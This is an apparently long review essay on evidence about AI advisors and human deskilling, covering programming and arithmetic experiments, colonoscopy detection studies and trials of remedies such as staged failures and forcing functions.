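Experiments that remove the AI advisor have mostly tested learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

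*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that people who had used the assistant scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, describes the gap as nearly two letter grades. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, mainly because some spent a long time writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs to check what an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators develop their skills through practice.

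More than half of these programmers had at least seven years' experience, and at every level of experience those without the assistant scored higher on average. None of them had known Trio before, so the lower scores reflect skill that was never acquired rather than skill that was lost. Experienced people can evidently have this problem too, since they are beginners with each new tool or procedure.

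Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
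| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no assistant, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked it for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so these results don't show that programmers can use AI safely by asking it to explain things. The groups are also tiny, and the best result comes from two people.

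Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens to stop it. An employer who asks staff to practise without AI may have the same problem.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a week. It might close if the programmers used Trio in other projects, or widen if they kept using the assistant in the same way. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which can write code without careful questions from the user.

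### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first two, participants solved a series of fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 chatbot beside the problems, preloaded with each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The third experiment did the same with reading comprehension.

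| Experiment | Solved after losing the AI | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second fractions experiment. But the first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, reasoning that they couldn't do fractions, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the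 gap was 6 points, down from 17 in the first.

Even this smaller gap shouldn't be called deskilling, because adults who have known how to add fractions since school don't forget it in ten minutes. The people without AI had just worked through 11 problems, so they were better practised for the last three. Those who lost the AI may also have made less effort, since pay didn't depend on the answers and anyone could skip a problem without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. A nurse or an engineer has stronger reasons to persist, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

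In the second experiment, results again varied with how people used the chatbot. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who had it but reported not using it solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who chose not to use it probably differed from the others in ways that a three-question test doesn't detect.

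Other trials involve longer periods of study. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and co-authors in which high-school pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4, then did worse once it was taken away than classmates who had never had access to it. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm. In another trial, by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting disadvantage. The participants in both trials were still learning the material, so these results, like Shen and Tamkin's, concern skills that people never acquired.

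### What the experiments leave out

No experiment described here tests deskilling properly. Researchers would need to recruit people who already had a skill, randomly assign some of them to work with an advisor for months, and test everyone unaided before and after. The colonoscopy studies followed experienced doctors for months but did not assign the AI at random. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied employees who had forgotten routine tasks when their firm withdrew its software. According to Lenharo, these employees were accountants who had relied on the software for more than a decade.

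The claim that people check a more accurate advisor less is plausible but largely untested. The evidence is much stronger for two other parts of Bainbridge's argument, as applied to advisors. Trained professionals do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and in some experiments they do worse with wrong advice than with none. People who let an assistant do the work can also finish a task without learning how to check it, at least as measured by a quiz a few minutes later.

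No one has tested how well people who learned a job with an AI advisor can catch its mistakes. The doctors who received wrong advice had mostly trained without AI, and the programmers who learned with AI never had to spot a mistake planted in its advice. To test this, an experimenter would have to train one group with the advisor and another without it, and then give both the same wrong advice.

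## Clinical records before and after AI was introduced

Hospital records can show how experienced doctors perform without an AI advisor after months of working with one. The most useful records come from colonoscopy. The doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor can usually remove them on the spot. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards.

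Detection software analyses the same video the doctor watches and marks anything that looks like a growth, and the doctor decides whether the mark is right. If the software misses a growth, the patient depends on the doctor's own search. How well doctors find growths with the software off is therefore a reasonable guide to whether they could catch what it misses, although they may search less carefully when it is on.

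### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that had joined a trial of AI software for colonoscopy. From late 2021 the software switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience, apparently counted from medical school.

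| Examinations without AI | Before (795) | After (648) | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Adenomas per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.01 (−0.34 to 0.36) |

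After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats a weak objection from the published debate, that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the other measures. Adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, are so rare that the confidence interval for their change also includes a 20% fall.

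The last row of the table fits the deskilling explanation less well. The detection rate fell by a fifth, but the number of adenomas found per affected patient stayed the same. If doctors had simply begun to overlook one adenoma in five, they would still have found at least one in many patients who had several, so the detection rate would have fallen by less than a fifth and the number found per affected patient would have dropped. The result looks slightly more like a group of patients with fewer adenomas, but the interval is too wide to decide between the two explanations.

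The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell at all four centres, and most at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why some centres fell further than others, but it wouldn't lower the overall average unless the centres' combined results had been unusually good that autumn.

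### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, two to five weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Most of the "after" examinations probably took place once screening had stopped. Without a control group of centres without AI, nobody can separate the effects of the software and the suspension.

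In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the sharp rise in workload might have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the count leaves out the screening examinations that had stopped, so their total workload may have risen much less than the count did. A change in the kind of patient seems at least as likely an explanation.

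The records show some of that change. The median age fell from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so a five-point fall in the older group's share would lower the detection rate by about one point. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Doctors found adenomas in 30% of men and 23% of women, so this increase should have raised the rate by about half a point. Neither shift comes close to explaining a fall of six points, and the adjusted odds ratio accounts for both. It can't account for information missing from the records, which give no reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

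Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI that winter, also below the 28.4% of the previous autumn. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful and the software only partly made up for it. But a different mix of patients, or anything else that affected every working day, could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

Gotkine (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection*, reports a similar, earlier result at an Israeli hospital. Its 30 gastroenterologists had a lower detection rate in the six months after the hospital introduced the software than in the six months before, even though they were using it.

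Budzyń and colleagues interpret the 25.3% differently. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about eight points on average. They argue that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided examinations in those trials no longer represent ordinary care, and the trials exaggerate the benefit. This is a good point if the deskilling is real, but the Polish figures alone can't establish that.

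### Skill or attention

Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and wondered whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. Three months could be long enough, since the pilots in Mengelkoch's 1971 experiment lost some of their memory for procedures after four months without flying. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, 648 in three months compared with 795 before AI was introduced. They were still using their skills every week, whereas Bainbridge's argument is about skills that people no longer use.

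Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This explanation is mostly about effort. The simplest check on it would have been withdrawal time (how long each doctor spent inspecting the lining while withdrawing the scope), but the researchers had no record of this.

In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the software was on. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. If so, doctors might keep this habit when the software is off. Levartovsky and Kopylov also worry about serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer, which the Polish detection rate mostly leaves out. In their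 reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the loss could be greater for these lesions because they take more mental effort to spot.

In the other letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but if it explained the Polish results, some other aspect of performance should have improved, and none of those measured did.

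Attention can change faster than skill. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's day. With AI, the detection rate was 49.9% in the first three examinations and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it was about 40% throughout. Doctors don't lose a skill within a day, so a ten-point difference can arise from something more temporary, perhaps weariness with the alerts. The steady rate without AI is also weak evidence that a busier schedule alone doesn't explain the Polish fall.

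### Three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had the detection software, and patients were equally distributed between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group.

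They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves up or down after each examination depending on the result. A lasting change in performance appears as a change in the total's slope. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived improved over the three years, even in rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant improvement or decline in those rooms.

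*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong for a study at one centre with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and a general improvement could hide a small loss of skill from using AI. The editorial notes that some of the researchers developed the software. It also mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

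Henry and East (2026) made the strongest challenge in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noticed that doctors had found more large adenomas in the group without AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This would be worse for patients than a loss of unaided skill, though it would be a problem with using the AI and not evidence of such a loss.

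The Japanese group's *Reply to Henry and East* gives rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, and 1.8% and 0.7% for invasive cancers. The corresponding counts are 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas, and 31 and 16 cancers. These counts fit the percentages only if the percentages are shares of all the growths found, not of patients. Software that finds many extra small growths will lower the share that is dangerous even if doctors miss nothing. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups, but cancers were still less common with AI, with a p-value of about 0.03 on a simple test.

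The Japanese group replied that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to need software to see them, and that the matching had probably missed some difference between the two groups of patients. That seems the more likely explanation, but imperfect matching also weakens the group's own result a little.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

The most informative newer study is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

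| | Before | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Both odds ratios adjust for differences between doctors but not between their patients. A change in the mix of doctors is the main reason the less experienced group seems to have kept over half of its gain. The three who had found growths least often at the start each did more than 90 examinations in the first phase and no more than 25 in the last, which raised the group's average. The odds ratio, which adjusts for this, shows almost no gain. The group's patients in the last phase were also older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make finding a growth more likely, so they could hide a small loss.

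Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. For the experienced doctors, the interval is still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. For all 13 doctors together, it is compatible with a fall from 30% to about 26%, but not a much larger one.

### What could reconcile the results

The Polish study tested doctors while they were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian study tested them after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. An average over a hundred or more examinations after removal could also hide poor performance in the first two weeks. This would matter a great deal to a hospital whose system fails without warning, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish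 doctors, or a worse one. But the difference in timing can't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI.

The Norwegian and Polish studies also counted different growths. The Norwegian study excluded growths under five millimetres, which a less attentive doctor is most likely to miss. Detection of advanced adenomas did not decline in Poland either. The Polish doctors may therefore have been missing mainly small adenomas, and the same effect could have gone undetected in Norway. The harm to patients would then be smaller than a six-point fall suggests.

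Doctors may also differ in how far they rely on the software. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, those in mid-career used the software as a safety net, and most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because the false alarms were distracting. Doctors who ignore the software have little to lose when it is removed. This pattern fits the experienced Norwegian doctors, whom the software did not help, but it fits the Polish doctors poorly, since people of their seniority should have relied on it least. The Polish doctors' software came on automatically, so they couldn't just leave it off. That might explain the difference, but 13 interviews are little evidence to go on.

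Or the fall in Poland may have had little to do with AI. Detection rates drift for many reasons, and a control group shows how much. Dominitz and his co-authors put the same software the Norwegians used into randomly selected hospitals for US veterans. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, 42 sites received the software and 97 served as controls. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the detection rate rose by four percentage points at the equipped sites and fell slightly at the others. This is good evidence that the software helps in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show how the same doctors would do if they lost it.

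Sánchez found direct evidence on unaided skill in only one study, the Polish one, although the Japanese and Norwegian studies also measured it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the studies as inconsistent, which is fairer. On balance, the studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists, at least over months to a few years, but a smaller or shorter loss remains possible.

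### Radiology and pathology

Records from other specialties provide less evidence about unaided skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Patient mortality did not change, although each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month.

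The rejection rate can't show whether the radiologists were losing their independence, as Bainbridge might have thought, or had learned that the software was usually right, because it doesn't show which flags were wrong. The later scans are also ambiguous. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been mistaken the first time, or the clot may have cleared. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none, so the department's average is a poor guide to how any one of them would handle an error.

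The clearest record in pathology concerns a change of test rather than AI. Heudel and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in medicine scoping review of risk* that when Britain began to screen for cervical cancer by testing for the virus that causes it, the number of cell samples for specialists to examine fell by 80% to 85%, and the number of laboratories fell from 45 to 8. These figures imply that each remaining laboratory handles about as many samples as before. The remaining specialists may therefore get plenty of practice, but far fewer laboratories are left to train new ones. An AI that took over routine slides could have the same effect, and a study that followed only experienced staff would not detect it.

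Some evidence on trainees points the other way. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and co-authors in which using detection software in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

### Separating lost skill from reduced effort

Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. So does Omer Ahmad, who wrote the journal's commentary on their study, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. But a crossover trial normally relies on the effect of the first treatment wearing off before the second begins, and the question here is whether the effect of using AI does wear off. Randomly assigning only some of the doctors to use AI for several months would avoid this problem, and testing them again without AI a month or two after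 they stopped would show whether any loss lasts.

The trial would need two kinds of test. In the first, doctors would perform ordinary colonoscopies with the software off. Researchers would measure withdrawal times and have some patients re-examined straight afterwards to find what the first doctor missed. In the second, doctors would review recorded examinations with known growths and have a strong incentive to try hard, such as a bonus for accuracy. If doctors do as well as before on the recordings but miss more in the clinic, they can still recognise a growth and are probably searching less carefully. If they do worse on both despite looking for just as long, they have probably lost skill. Recordings can't test how well a doctor steers the camera, so the repeat examinations would have to cover that.

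Eye tracking would help to distinguish poor searching from poor recognition. A doctor who never looks at a growth has searched badly, while one who looks straight at it and moves on has failed to recognise it. The distinction still isn't perfectly sharp, because searching systematically is itself a skill, and a habit of waiting for the AI's marks could become hard to break. Measuring how quickly doctors recover would also help. If a reminder or a few days without AI restores the old detection rate, the hospital has a much easier problem than if doctors need months of retraining.

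Such a trial would need about 1,700 unaided examinations in each group both before and after, or nearly 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% that occurs only in the AI group. That total is about five times the number of unaided examinations in the Polish study, but a small fraction of the 334,000 colonoscopies in the study of US veterans' hospitals. The trial would need still more examinations because those by the same doctor tend to resemble one another.

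## Trials of ways to keep people able to take over

Bainbridge proposed remedies as well as ironies. She offered them as suggestions for discussion, and she saw a difficulty with nearly every one.

| Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift | Some plants would find the idea laughable, and need a simulator instead |
| Operators practise on a simulator | Fast, accurate reactions require an expensive one, and nobody can simulate an unknown fault |
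| Alarms draw attention to rare events, with further alarms in case the first ones fail | A mass of flashing red lights confuses people |
| Displays show what the readings should be | Operators won't watch them if the computer hardly ever fails, and may lose them in an emergency |
| The process shuts down automatically where that is simple and cheap | Some processes, such as a flight, can't stop |
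| Automatic systems fail obviously | A controller that compensates for a fault hides it, so something also has to watch for unusual movements |
| The computer decides by a method and at a pace that people can follow | This may not be the most efficient method |

Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process. Pictures of a control panel could teach people to recognise some faults, provided the faults show up in steady readings and there is time to wait for the readings to settle. Neither method prepares people for unforeseen faults. Trainers may not even know how a plant would behave in a fault they can predict but have never seen. She therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, for example by simulating rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't.

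Hospitals have an advantage here because old scans with known outcomes are cheap, realistic practice material, although the labels in an archive cover only the errors that somebody eventually found.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested something close to Bainbridge's period of hands-on control in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. People did three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system handled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. The control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

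All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more afterward.

The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until the next shift. It is also unclear why the manual period helped. People may have learned how the gauges behave, or the change may have reminded them that the gauges were part of their job, in which case a reminder alone might work as well. The experimenters could tell who needed the task back because they had planted the failures themselves and knew who was missing them. An employer whose system rarely fails has no comparable record of who misses failures.

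This is a simple form of adaptive automation, in which the machine takes on more work when a person is busy and gives some back when the person is less busy. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists seven studies as evidence that this approach improves performance and awareness, reduces workload and maintains skills. The gauge experiment is one of the seven, but it lasted an hour and a half, which is too short to show that anyone has kept a skill.

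Bainbridge had already noticed two obstacles to sharing work in this way. People take time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch. They also have to know which tasks the computer is handling, or they have the same trouble as a team whose members don't know who is responsible for what.

### Displays that let people check

In the air traffic control experiment that Wickens describes, the researchers also tested a different remedy by giving half of the 48 participants an extra display. It showed the aircraft's heights in profile, which an ordinary radar screen doesn't do. After several blocks of perfect advice, the first wrong recommendation would have brought two aircraft too close together.

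The display improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the first piece of wrong advice. People who had it also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Wickens hopes that such displays are a "free lunch", because the alternative, returning some decisions to people, would lose some of the benefit of automation.

The extra display gave the controllers independent evidence, much as the catheter did for Adam Hart, by showing the aircraft's heights, which they needed to judge the advice. A display that explains the machine's own reasoning may not help as much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.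 A doctor can quickly check a circle that an advisor has drawn on a scan, but may find three paragraphs supporting a rare diagnosis harder to check than the patient's notes.

Clear displays might also leave operators with less skill in the long term, even if they improve awareness at first. Bainbridge pointed to memory research showing that people remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so good that they could take it in without thinking. Wickens's experiment couldn't detect a later loss of skill because it tested people while they had the display.

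### How long a refresher lasts

Little is known about how often people need to practise to stay skilled at checking an advisor. Gan and Gan cite research showing that cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy fade faster than physical ones, which suggests that people who review diagnoses may lose their skill relatively quickly. In safety-critical jobs, how long a skill lasts also depends on the initial training, the refresher training and the complexity of the task.

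Refresher training costs much more if reviewers lose their skill quickly. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors without the machine after a refresher, and the hospital wants them never to fall below 80%. They would need a refresher every five months if they lost two percentage points a month, but only every 20 months if they lost half a point. These numbers are invented. To get real ones, a hospital would have to test the same staff several times without the machine.

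Evidence on how to teach a skill is better than evidence on how to maintain one. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation combined with deliberate practice did better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. This doesn't show how well an occasional simulator session protects a skill during months of work with an advisor. Gan and Gan also warn that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work, and that counting hours of training doesn't show that anyone learned. Casner and his co-authors' results support that warning, since training on puzzling instrument readings didn't seem to help the pilots they tested.

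Practice on real cases avoids the problem of realism, but it can harm some patients. If a clinic with the same results as the Swedish breast-screening trial switched off the AI for a tenth of its patients, it would miss about one extra cancer for every 7,000 women it screened. Practising on old scans would take staff time but wouldn't put any patient at risk.

### Training with an aid that fails

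Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Staging failures during training doesn't make the real system less reliable, and researchers in Berlin tested this approach with the same kind of simulated space capsule that Manzey and his colleagues used.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students spent one session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. For half of the students, it also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and, at the end, gave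 one wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The groups differed greatly at the first missed fault, though each had only about ten people. By the second, the students who had only been warned had nearly caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from the training, but in a real plant that one failure might cause an accident.

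The training did not reduce the other kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the rate was about the same in both groups. Most of those who followed the advice hadn't looked at every reading they needed to check it, but about a fifth had.

An earlier experiment by the Berlin group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. When the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training, people checked its diagnoses more carefully afterwards, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. Trainers would therefore have to stage a failure of every function, which is feasible for an aid with two functions but much harder for a chatbot that summarises records, suggests diagnoses and drafts prescriptions.

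*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and these results add some detail. A warning alone did little, whereas experiencing a failure greatly reduced one type of error. But the students took the test on the same day as the training, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change how the advice appears. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts automatic agreement, for instance by making people wait for the advice or commit to an answer before they see it. In the best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. A simulated AI suggested replacements but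 picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system seemed, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

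Forcing functions reduced deference, but people still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all the questions did not noticeably improve. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an ordinary explanation and 67% with a forcing function. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticizes forcing functions for reducing reliance on correct advice.

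That loss would matter more with a better advisor. If the two effects stayed the same size and the advisor were wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, the forcing function would save about two of those ten cases and lose about 50 of the other 990. The drop of five points is a rough estimate and could be partly due to chance, and professionals who know their subject might lose less. Even so, a hospital with a very accurate advisor should measure this loss before it makes everyone answer first. It could also use the forcing function only for cases where the advisor is more likely to be wrong, if it can identify them.

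*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the main trade-off as between better decisions and users' patience, because people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The 2021 ratings suggest that the burden on users is modest. People rated the system about 0.3 points more complex on a five-point scale, but there was no significant difference in how much they trusted it, how hard they found the task or how much they wanted to use it. However, the whole study took about 15 minutes, and a clinician who has to answer first 40 times a day might be less patient.

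The benefit also depended on the person. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy mental effort. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms alone and then again with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their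 confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Committing to an answer first lets people compare it with the AI's advice, but they can still abandon their answer without looking at the image again.

The clinicians in the ear study, who overrode the advice well, also made their diagnoses before seeing it. But that study had no group that saw the advice first, so diagnosing first may not be why they overrode it well.

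### Why a practised expert may still defer

An operator needs awareness, skill and willingness at the same time to override a machine, so improving one of them may achieve little if another is the weak point. For example, an operator might notice 90% of the machine's errors, be able to work out the right action for 90% of those, and be willing to overrule the machine in 30% of the cases where they can work it out. They would successfully override 24% of its errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3). Training that made their skill perfect would raise this only to 27%, while doubling their willingness would raise it to 49%.

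The Berlin students had practised diagnosing faults by hand, yet most accepted the wrong diagnosis, including some who had seen the evidence against it. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, which Sánchez describes, also did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. More practice at reading mammograms might have helped them a little, but they could already do it much better than they did when given wrong suggestions.

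Forcing people to think for themselves when they lack the skill is the opposite mistake. In the 2021 experiment, people without AI chose the right ingredient only 49% of the time on the questions that the AI got wrong, so people would probably have got about half of those questions wrong even if a forcing function had stopped them from deferring to the AI at all. Similarly, the junior residents in the ear study were usually wrong when they refused the AI's advice.

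The losses aren't completely separate, since practice can give people the confidence to object. Having people answer before they see the advice could also help with both skill and deference, though it saves little time. It is unknown whether this preserves skill over months, because the experiments have tested people while they had the advice, not after long use.

### What hospitals are doing

Lenharo reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), notes that there is still little evidence of widespread deskilling. Hospitals are therefore acting mostly on a plausible risk rather than a measured loss of skill.

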